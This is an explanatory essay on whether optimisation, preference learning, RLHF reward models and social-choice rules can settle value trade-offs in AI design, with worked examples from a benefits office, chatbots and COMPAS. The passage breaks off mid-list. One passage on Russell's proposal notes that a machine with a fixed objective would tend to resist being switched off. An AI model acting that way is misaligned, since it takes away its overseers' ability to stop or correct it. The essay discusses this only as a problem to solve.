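# Whether technical methods can settle value trade-offs in AI system design

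## What it means to settle a value trade-off

A value trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one thing people care about means getting less of another. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often face such choices. A stricter fraud filter stops more fraud but also blocks more honest customers. A self-driving car that brakes at the slightest sign of danger hits fewer pedestrians but takes longer to get its passengers home. Engineers apply many technical methods to these choices, including optimisation, statistical learning from people's preferences, formal analysis, hazard analysis, safety standards and testing. People disagree about how much these methods leave for someone to decide.

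### One model, three thresholds

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications and uses a model to estimate the probability p that each one needs investigation. The office can err by investigating someone who did nothing wrong (a false positive) or by passing an application that needed investigation (a false negative). Let c_FP be the harm of a wrongful investigation and c_FN the harm of a missed case, and assume correct decisions do no harm.

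The applicant is in the clear with probability 1 − p, so an investigation costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Leaving the application alone costs p × c_FN on average. Investigation is therefore the cheaper course whenever

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the simpler version in which correct decisions incur no penalty. The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about three in ten of the applications it marks 0.3 need investigation.

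Suppose the model is calibrated and sorts the 1,000 applications into four groups by the probability that they need investigation: 100 at 0.9, 200 at 0.6, 300 at 0.3 and 400 at 0.1. About 340 of them then need investigation. Here is what the office should do under three different views of the costs.

| Cost of a wrongful investigation : cost of a missed case | Best threshold | Applications investigated | Wrongful investigations | Missed cases |
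|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 0.2 | 600 | 300 | 40 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 300 | 90 | 130 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 250 |

An applicant with a probability of 0.3 is investigated in the top row but not in the other two, although the applicant and the model are the same in all three. Each row's threshold is the right one for a particular weighting of missed cases against wrongful investigations. If a missed case is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation, the total harm is 300 + 4 × 40 = 460 units at the 0.2 threshold, compared with 610 at the 0.5 threshold.

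Mathematics gives the best threshold once the costs are known. Ling and Sheng mention that domain experts can supply the costs or some other method can learn them, and that researchers usually treat them as given. The costs need not be sums of money. Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness. He also showed that any table of costs for a two-way choice can be reduced to a single number, the threshold, without changing the decision. That number therefore has to reflect whatever the office believes about public money or the indignity of an investigation.

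Often nobody picks the threshold. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default and acknowledges that it is most likely not the best threshold for the task. A default of 0.5 amounts to a cost ratio of 1:1. Ranking models by accuracy, the share of decisions they get right, implies the same ratio. In the benefits office, the 0.5 threshold is the most accurate, with 780 correct decisions against 660 and 740. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them. They object that in criminal sentencing, accuracy treats wrongful imprisonment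 and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal systems reject. In prostate cancer screening, a missed tumour can kill and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, and patients differ over how to weigh the two.

Technical work can still narrow the dispute over costs. Elkan examined the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan applications. The table set the cost of lending to a defaulter at 5, of refusing someone who would have repaid at 1, and of any correct decision at 0. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusals should be equal, but the table has 0 and 1. If the bank lends to one defaulter and one repayer and refuses one of each, it loses 4 overall. If it makes four loans that are all repaid, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table implies 6. A bank can find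 and correct such an error without debating anybody's values. However, the table covers only the bank's cash flow and leaves out the effect of a refusal on the applicant.

People also don't always need to agree on an exact ratio. In the benefits office, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 selects the same 600 applications, so officials whose ratios run from 1:9 to 3:7 can disagree about the ratio and still select the same applications. Flores and colleagues build on this tolerance for cases where nobody can name one threshold in advance. They propose scoring models by their average cost over a plausible interval of thresholds, say 5 to 20 per cent for a medical test, though someone still has to set the ends of the interval.

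### Narrowing, choosing and having the authority to choose

Settling a value trade-off can mean finding out which designs are feasible and discarding the bad ones, choosing among the designs that remain, or giving that choice authority over people who disagree with it.

Calculation is best at ruling out inferior designs. A chart can show every design that the office could build as a dot, with wrongful investigations along the bottom and missed cases up the side. The three thresholds are dots running from upper left to lower right. A cruder model that produces 150 wrongful investigations and 200 missed cases is *dominated* by the 0.5 threshold, which produces 90 and 130. Nobody who cares only about those two errors has a reason to choose the cruder model. Removing every dominated design leaves the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible designs where doing better on one goal means doing worse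 on another. Better data or a better model can move the whole frontier towards the corner where both errors are rare.

Whether a design is dominated depends on which goals the chart includes, though. If the office also counts how unevenly wrongful investigations fall on groups of applicants, the cruder model may spread them more evenly, which would put it on the frontier.

Choosing a point on the frontier takes a different kind of judgement. Moving from the 0.5 threshold to the 0.2 threshold catches 90 more cases and wrongly investigates 210 more people. An official should make the move only if they think a missed case is worse than about two and a third wrongful investigations. Calculation makes the choice precise, and a computer can pick the threshold once the official has made the value judgement of how many wrongful investigations are as bad as one missed case.

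Suppose the director of the office chooses 0.2 and explains why. The people she wrongly investigates may accept her arithmetic and still deny that she had the authority to set the ratio. Authority comes from sources such as law, elections, consent and office, and a design can be optimal without it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), describes how programmers who must turn an imprecise policy into code fill the gaps with their own judgement, and so take policymaking power from the body that was supposed to hold it.

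### Where values enter

Value judgments are easy to see in the cost ratio because it is a number, but other choices are made before anyone sets it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues these choices for systems that use predictions to make decisions about people, starting with the choice of goal. A criminal court may want both to detain fewer people before trial and to protect the public, and Mitchell and colleagues note that more data will not resolve a genuine conflict between goals.

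Designers turn the goal into an *objective function*, the quantity that they build or train a system to maximize or minimize. In the benefits office it is expected cost. They also need a *target variable*, the measurable outcome that the model learns to predict, which is often a stand-in for what they care about. Courts care about crime, but their models usually predict arrest, so a group that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct will look more criminal in the data. A university that admits students on their predicted grades is using one measurable result of higher education in place of its purposes. The right target is often not obvious, and the lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) list its definition as one of the data miner's tasks.

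Settling a trade-off also requires deciding whose interests count, and how much. The usual ways of scoring a model treat all errors as equally harmful, even though being refused a loan for a degree and being refused one for a holiday home do different amounts of harm. Someone must also decide which actions to consider. A court system that offers judges only release, bail or detention leaves out text-message reminders, childcare and bus fares, all of which might help defendants get to court. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one can use mathematical definitions of fairness to certify how a court distributes its decisions without learning whether any of the available decisions is acceptable.

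Leaving out childcare and bus fares is an example of drawing a system boundary. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, use the term "bounding box" for the frame that a research field puts around its problem. They ask how the contents of the box relate to the wider world, and who takes part in agreeing on the box. Software rarely produces its effects alone, so many researchers prefer to study the *sociotechnical system*, meaning the software together with the people, organisations, rules and surroundings that determine what it does. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a case from an automated assessment of who should get a publicly funded caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered that an applicant had none because the applicant was an amputee. The problem lay in how the form, the assessor and the eligibility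 rules fitted together, and it is hard to blame the software or even the assessor's literal answer.

In safety engineering, a *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders have declared unacceptable, such as an injury or the wrongful denial of a benefit. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system, such as having records that understate what applicants need, that leads to a loss in unfavourable conditions. *Risk* combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. The definition of loss already contains a value judgement, because stakeholders have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable.

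All of this assumes a decision to build the system. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think the question of whether to build it should come before other questions of fairness. For example, engineers can equalise the error rates of facial analysis between racial groups, but this doesn't address the concern of someone who fears that a government will use it for oppression.

### Ignorance and disagreement

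Two officials who want different thresholds may disagree about the facts. For example, one may think the model's probabilities are too high, and a few months of records should settle that. They may instead agree about every probability but weigh the two errors differently, in which case even many more records may not help. In practice the two kinds of dispute mix, because the harm of a wrongful investigation depends partly on facts the office can find out, such as how long it lasts and whether the rent goes unpaid in the meantime.

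In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg drew a related distinction, using "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put in the language of science but that science cannot answer. Most of his examples are questions of fact, though he is often remembered for separating science from values. One example is whether a yearly radiation dose of 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, as a straight line drawn from higher doses suggests. Testing this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about eight billion mice. A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, accepted Weinberg's distinction and called for dividing trans-scientific questions into those that science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet.

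Values enter Weinberg's argument in his last class of examples, on priorities within science, and in his discussion of the supersonic airliner. He considered it a scientific question whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer, but the decision to build the aircraft depended on ethical and aesthetic values. Where people do not share those values, he concluded, the decision has to be political. He also saw that engineers can sometimes make a dispute unnecessary. American regulators had allowed average doses of up to 170 millirems a year near nuclear plants, which critics thought too high. Engineers then moved the frontier shown in the chart by learning to build reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less, and the regulators began lowering the limit.

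Weinberg would have scientists answer the questions they can and leave the rest to politics. The political theorist Langdon Winner questioned whether the technical part is itself free of politics. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) examines the claim that people can judge machines and structures by their political qualities as well as their efficiency. On that view, a threshold in the benefits office's software is already an exercise of power over applicants, whether or not anyone debated it.

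Rehak (2025) makes a version of this argument about AI. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* criticises "apolitical optimization", the hope that AI can produce neutral solutions to political problems, and compares three uses. Predicting when a machine part will fail needs little negotiation, since almost everyone accepts both the goal and the means. Most people want pupils to learn more, but many object to tracking pupils' behaviour and social connections to achieve this. For "better political decisions", people do not even agree on the goal. An optimiser needs an objective function, and people have to negotiate one first when the matter is contested, so Rehak argues that it is circular to expect the optimiser to supply the agreement. If an AI system calculated that the optimal city has no cars, residents would immediately start arguing about how its designers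 had modelled the city.

I find no step in this argument that depends on how capable the system is, which matters because capabilities change fast.

A stronger optimiser still needs an objective. The argument doesn't rule out that computation might help with the negotiation itself, for instance by learning what people value and looking for terms they could accept.

Researchers and engineers take four main views on whether technical methods can settle value trade-offs. Some hold that a system can learn values from people's choices and judgements and combine them by computation. Others hold that formal methods, such as fairness measures, reveal trade-offs but that someone else must make the choice. A third, more political view is that the people the system affects should decide. Many safety engineers hold that safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, so adjusting the software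 alone cannot ensure it. Hazard-analysis methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are based on this view. The four views lead to different advice on three practical questions: how much risk is tolerable and for whom, whether engineers can write requirements before people have agreed on the values behind them, and whether an evaluation can show that a system is acceptable.

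## The view that values can be learned and combined by computation

Supporters of this view treat values as facts about people that a computer can estimate and combine, much as the benefits office estimates the chance that an application needs investigation. Officials can compare particular outcomes, even if few could say offhand how many wrongful investigations are as bad as one missed case. An official who would accept three wrongful investigations to prevent one missed case, but not six, shows that she considers a missed case between three and six times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The best threshold for investigating an application is then an estimated chance between 0.14 and 0.25, a range narrow enough for the office to decide whom to investigate from her two answers.

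A written ratio also has advantages over judging each file by feel. An official who relies on intuition may treat similar applicants differently in the morning and the afternoon without noticing. The written ratio applies to everyone, and an applicant's lawyer can quote and challenge it.

### Putting numbers on values

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed three principles for AI that learns from people's choices. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. By preferences he means everything a person might care about in how the future goes. The uncertainty matters because a machine with a fixed objective will usually do worse at it if it lets someone switch it off. If the machine is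 unsure of its objective, a person reaching for the switch gives it useful evidence that it is about to do harm.

Governments already infer weights from behaviour when they do cost-benefit analysis. For example, economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how much extra pay workers want for riskier jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted that value for analyses that use 2023 prices. At that value, a $40 million road barrier that prevents five deaths is worth building, because preventing those deaths is worth $66 million.

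Figures like this expose inconsistencies between programmes. Suppose a road programme spends $2 million for each death it prevents and a rail programme spends $50 million. Moving money from rail to road would save more lives for the same budget, but this is hard to see until someone works out both figures. The official value also includes a judgement that can't be derived from people's behaviour. Richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk, so an analyst who relied only on behaviour would put a higher value on their lives. The Department tells analysts to use one national figure whatever the age or income of the people at risk.

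Behaviour is less help to someone who doesn't know what she ought to value. For her, the philosopher William MacAskill recommends maximising *expected choiceworthiness*, an approach that he, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). She gives each moral theory T a probability p(T), scores each option a by how choiceworthy it is under that theory, and adds up:

EC(a) = Σ p(T) × CW_T(a).

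Suppose an official can't decide whether a missed case is as bad as a wrongful investigation or four times as bad. If the errors are equally bad, the 0.5 threshold does 220 units of harm and the 0.2 threshold does 340. If a missed case is four times as bad, the totals are 610 and 460. Of the two thresholds, she should choose 0.2 if she is more than 44 per cent confident that a missed case is four times as bad.

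That calculation counts a wrongful investigation as one unit of harm under both opinions. She could equally count a missed case as one unit under both, and then she would need to be 76 per cent confident. Her probabilities don't determine which unit to hold fixed. MacAskill and his co-authors recognise this problem, and where two theories have no common unit, they suggest rescaling both sets of scores to have the same variance. Where a theory only ranks options, they suggest using a voting rule, the Borda count.

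The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known mathematical argument for combining different people's values by addition, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, are consistent enough to represent as expected utility. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. These assumptions imply that society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Roughly, this is because the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two results, both for each person and for society, and only a weighted sum (give or take a constant) preserves these averages.

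Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society may care about how it reaches a result. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just handing the kidney to one of them, but under an equally weighted sum the toss is worth no more than giving it to either patient. Expected utility theory also assumes that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Philosophers who think some values are on a par reject this assumption. Even someone who accepts every assumption still has to choose the weights and a common scale. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her ten times as much influence on the sum.

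### How a chatbot learns preferences

AI companies apply the idea on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they use to train chatbots. First they show people, called annotators, a prompt and two possible responses, and ask which is better. Then they assume that each response y has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and that the chance of someone preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between the scores:

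P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred if the gap between the scores is 1, 88 per cent if it is 2, and 95 per cent if it is 3.

Next, engineers train a neural network called a reward model to produce the scores. They adjust it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the penalty is 0.31 if the network scored the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. The trained network can also score responses that nobody has compared.

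Finally, the engineers train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that weighting the reward heavily in this training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.2. By the standard formula, if the engineers weight the reward and the penalty equally, the trained chatbot gives the higher-scoring response 55 per cent of the time. If they weight the reward ten times as heavily, it does so 88 per cent of the time.

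Learning from annotators' preferences works well when annotators want the same thing and differ only because they sometimes make mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) attributes much of RLHF's practical success to cases where the target is well defined. When annotators want different things, though, a single score per response has to combine their preferences in some way.

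### The hidden voting rule

Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem, called social choice, for centuries. Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow required the rule to produce a complete ranking without cycles from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's order of A and B must also depend only on how individuals order A and B, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that the only rules meeting all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always follows one person's strict preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, report that the usual response is to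 weaken independence, which leaves many possible rules.

Suppose 55 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. The Borda count gives each response two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for last place, so B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. B wins because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 45 people rank A last. If C were not available, A would beat B by 55 to 45, even though nobody thinks C is better than B. Arrow's independence condition forbids the ranking of two options from depending on a third in this way.

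Suppose a company collects comparisons from these 100 people, showing each pair equally often, and fits a reward model. The best fit gives B a reward about 0.53 higher than A's and about 1.52 higher than C's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer B to A 63 per cent of the time. Only 45 per cent of them do, but the chatbot will still learn to favour B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this always happens when pairs are sampled evenly, data are unlimited and the model can give every response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. In the example, the average win rates are 72.5 per cent for B, 55 per cent for A and 22.5 per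 cent for C, which are the Borda points divided by 200.

The engineers have chosen a voting rule, though they may have thought they were only estimating what people want. A small change in how they prepared the data would have given them a different one. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's answer. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the chatbot will learn to favour A.

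According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours responses that few people strongly object to, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner. People have to decide what they want from a voting rule before they can say which winner is right.

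The outcome also depends on which responses the annotators see. Suppose responses are drawn at random, with A and B equally common. A gets a higher reward than B if C makes up less than a tenth of the draw, and a lower reward if C is more common. A language model can produce many near-copies of one answer, so whether A or B gets the higher reward may depend on how often the model happened to paraphrase C. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, fixed this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. To use their method, engineers must decide how to measure similarity, and hence when two answers count as the same.

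The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55 supporters of A pretend to rank C above B, A still has 110 points, C rises to 100 and B falls to 90, so A wins. Some rules remove this incentive. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Here it would choose A with 55 per cent probability and B with 45 per cent. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but some people will dislike leaving the result to chance.

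Other failures look more like engineering defects than value choices. Everyone in the example prefers B to C, and any sensible method should preserve that order. But Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model, which scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The model uses the same weights for every comparison, so weights that fit the other comparisons well can put the unanimous pair in the wrong order. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) investigates whether larger reward models and better comparison data can help, and conjectures that its impossibility results extend to transformers, the networks behind chatbots, when their architecture is fixed. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preference less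 often than the standard linear fit. Hardly anyone would defend overriding a unanimous preference, so researchers can work on this problem without settling a dispute about values.

### How strongly people feel

Comparisons record which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain ten. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so training with the reward model will make the chatbot omit it.

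Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method working from comparisons alone can always rank responses correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. The reward model does so in some cases, such as when disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit can be lost this way. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each user's comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own utilities. The parameter β, which is the same for all users, sets how reliably they pick the response they prefer.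 At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 0.2 more to them 73 per cent of the time. The main analysis covers one prompt at a time and an unlimited number of users.

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is about 40 per cent of the achievable average. The proof uses a passionate minority. Suppose 11.2 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others, while everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.05 from each of the others. At β = 5 every comparison in this population is an even split, so a method that sees only comparisons can't tell which response is special. But the special response has an average utility of 0.112 and the others average 0.044.

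RLHF can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, even if training can change the chatbot's behaviour by any amount. If the chatbot has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the worst case grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit under some ways of choosing which pairs of responses annotators compare. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues got the exponential result from a case where annotators mostly compared responses that the original chatbot rarely gave. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses match the ones the original chatbot tends to give.

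Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the theoretical limit exactly. Without using a reward score, it looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in an average comparison. This also helps when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a mix can give some probability to all three responses, while a single score for each cannot match all three preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that, under general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of annotators grows.

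All these bounds describe worst cases, and an actual chatbot may do much better. They also assume that the goal is to maximise average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the equal response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator provide enough information to maximise whichever measure of welfare designers prefer. Designers would still have to choose the measure themselves.

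### What people ask for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the PRISM survey, in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries wrote two to five sentences in their own words about how an AI model should behave. One researcher sorted all the answers into categories of values. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and a language model coded the full set for comparison. The two people agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the paper's percentages are approximate.

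Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49 per cent of respondents, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23 per cent and usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts with sources, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and some wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress. A reward model could learn that annotators like truthful answers without learning which of these three to give when they conflict.

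People wanted opposite things on some points. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent didn't. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will say or do, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent rejected them. One respondent said that a book detailing suicide methods had helped reduce their suicidal thoughts, and that they were frustrated when a chatbot refused to help them role-play coming out to a transphobic parent.

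Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the guardrail dispute "ultimately moral, not empirical", because the two camps disagree about the value of unfiltered truth and about how much risk of harm is acceptable. Evidence can still narrow the dispute, for instance by showing how often a refusal prevents harm. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat some other conflicts as trade-offs that developers should explain to users. For example, they cite Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that making a model warmer made it less accurate, so a user who wants both may have to decide which matters more. Future engineers may be able to reduce that conflict by building models that lose less accuracy when they are made warmer.

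The study also raises doubts about treating choices as evidence of values. The researchers examined 50 of the survey's conversations with chatbots and found 12 responses that contained factual claims. Nine of those responses had at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the response with the most mistakes. These users may have valued accuracy and missed the errors, but their choices would still count as preferences for the worse responses in training a reward model.

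The answers are first thoughts from online workers who write English, and a person who didn't mention privacy may still care about it. The study is therefore better evidence that people disagree than it is of how many people worldwide hold each view.

### Choosing a rule openly, or giving each user their own

Conitzer and colleagues think that social choice theory can guide developers as well as criticise them. Developers could state the properties they want and look for a voting rule that has them, instead of getting a rule by accident. In the example with 100 people, developers who want to respect every head-to-head majority should choose A, while those who want to avoid responses that many people rank last have a reason to choose B. Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to produce fairer systems that more people accept. They also expect better answers to factual questions, since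 a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important.

Choosing a rule for combining values by its properties would be a clear improvement over using one adopted by accident. Researchers can prove which properties are compatible and which rules have them. However, Arrow's theorem shows that a rule can't always have every property people find attractive, and people who disagree about the outcome may also disagree about which property to give up.

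Personalisation avoids some of these disputes, because a user who likes brief, formal answers can have them without imposing them on anyone else. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half the users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average utility of 0.5. If the system can identify each user's group, it can give everyone the response they prefer, for an average of 1.

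Brodkey and colleagues extended Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as parents and people who work from home. Their method achieves the optimal worst-case guarantee of Gölz and colleagues for every listed group at once, comparing each group's result with the best that any single policy could do for that group. They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person for training. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving coffees completely at random. Ordinary Nash learning therefore did worse than chance for its worst-off group, even though it raised average welfare. The method still requires someone to list the groups, and Brodkey and colleagues chose theirs by judgement after looking at part of the data.

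A developer can also wait to choose the weights until someone uses the system. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* compares training a model on one fixed set of weights with keeping a wider range of responses and choosing among them once the user's goals are known. The fixed model loses value whenever the user's goals differ from those used in training. The benefits office can likewise keep a calibrated model and set the threshold later, or build one cost ratio into the model from the start.

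But the office can't let each applicant choose a threshold. Almost everyone would choose 1 to avoid investigation, and taxpayers would cover the missed cases. Personalisation causes problems whenever one user's setting affects other people. Suppose a car company lets each owner decide how readily the car brakes. Owners in a hurry may choose late braking, but pedestrians, who bear much of the risk, have no say in the setting.

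In the two-response example, personalisation can stop helping when a response harms a bystander. With one user of each type, giving each their favourite response produces a total utility of 2, while giving both the first response produces 1. If the second response lowers a bystander's utility by 1.5, the personalised total falls to 0.5, so total utility is higher when both users get the first response. Brodkey and colleagues measure the utility that users get from their own responses, so their guarantees don't cover the bystander.

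In the guardrail dispute, a novelist who wants a realistic poisoning scene may accept any risk to herself, but someone else could use the same setting to plan a murder. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a proposal by Kirk and colleagues called "personalisation within bounds", which lets users adjust a model to their liking as long as they respect community rules. The community still has to agree on those rules, which brings back the problem of combining people's values in the cases where those values conflict most.

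Voting can include the bystanders, but it may not protect them. If 90 car owners each save a minute by braking late and 10 pedestrians face a higher risk of serious injury, late braking wins by 90 votes to 10. Adding up utilities may reverse the result if someone has measured how bad the injuries are and put them on the same scale as minutes. With enough owners, though, the saved minutes will outweigh any fixed amount of injury. People who find that unacceptable can rule out some risks before any vote or sum, but they still have to decide which ones.

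### The choices that remain

In the example with 100 people, the winner depends on choices made before the computation. B wins when the Borda count is applied to all 100 people and all three responses. Each change below makes A win instead.

| Choice | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electorate | Recruit 70 people who rank A, B, C and 30 who rank B, C, A | A 140, B 130, C 30 |
| Options | Leave out C | A 55, B 45 |
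| Rule | Count majority contests won | A 2, B 1, C 0 |
| Weight given to intensity | Average the utilities, when A's supporters care much more than B's | A 0.96, B 0.51, C 0.43 |

In the last row, the 55 people value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the other 45 value B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9. If instead the 45 felt strongly and the 55 were nearly indifferent between A and B, averaging would choose B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so only a method that measures intensity can distinguish them.

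Companies often make these choices through ordinary project decisions. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI, which determines whose preferences count. They suggest drawing a representative sample of the people the system affects, or letting those people elect representatives. Developers have also run exercises to gather public input, but they usually decide whom to consult and about what.

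Which options annotators should judge is equally unsettled. They usually choose between two responses that a model has written, but they could instead write their own, or judge a mix of responses to a controversial question. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, informative about values and usable in training, and they describe two formats that fall short. An open comment box is natural and informative, but current methods struggle to use the comments. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy and a computer can use the result, but it reveals nothing about anyone's values.

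People could vote on all these matters, but they would first need an electorate, a list of options and a rule for that vote.

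## The view that formal methods reveal trade-offs but do not choose

Some researchers accept that people must make choices before a computer can combine their values, and they use mathematics for a more limited purpose. A proof can show that no design will meet every goal at once, and a calculation can show how much worse each design does on one goal in order to do better on another. Someone still has to decide which goal matters more.

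Formal methods are useful even if they only reveal trade-offs. A proof that two goals are incompatible applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. A city that knows that two kinds of fairness conflict can stop funding research into a model that has both, and it can ask a company selling a "fair" model which kind it lacks. The best-known proofs concern risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime.

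### The dispute over COMPAS

Some American courts use COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

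Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal errors follow from the equal reliability. Her argument uses four quantities for a group of N defendants:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- TPR is the true positive rate: among those who reoffend, the share whom the tool flags as high risk.
- PPV is the positive predictive value: among those whom the tool flags, the share who reoffend.
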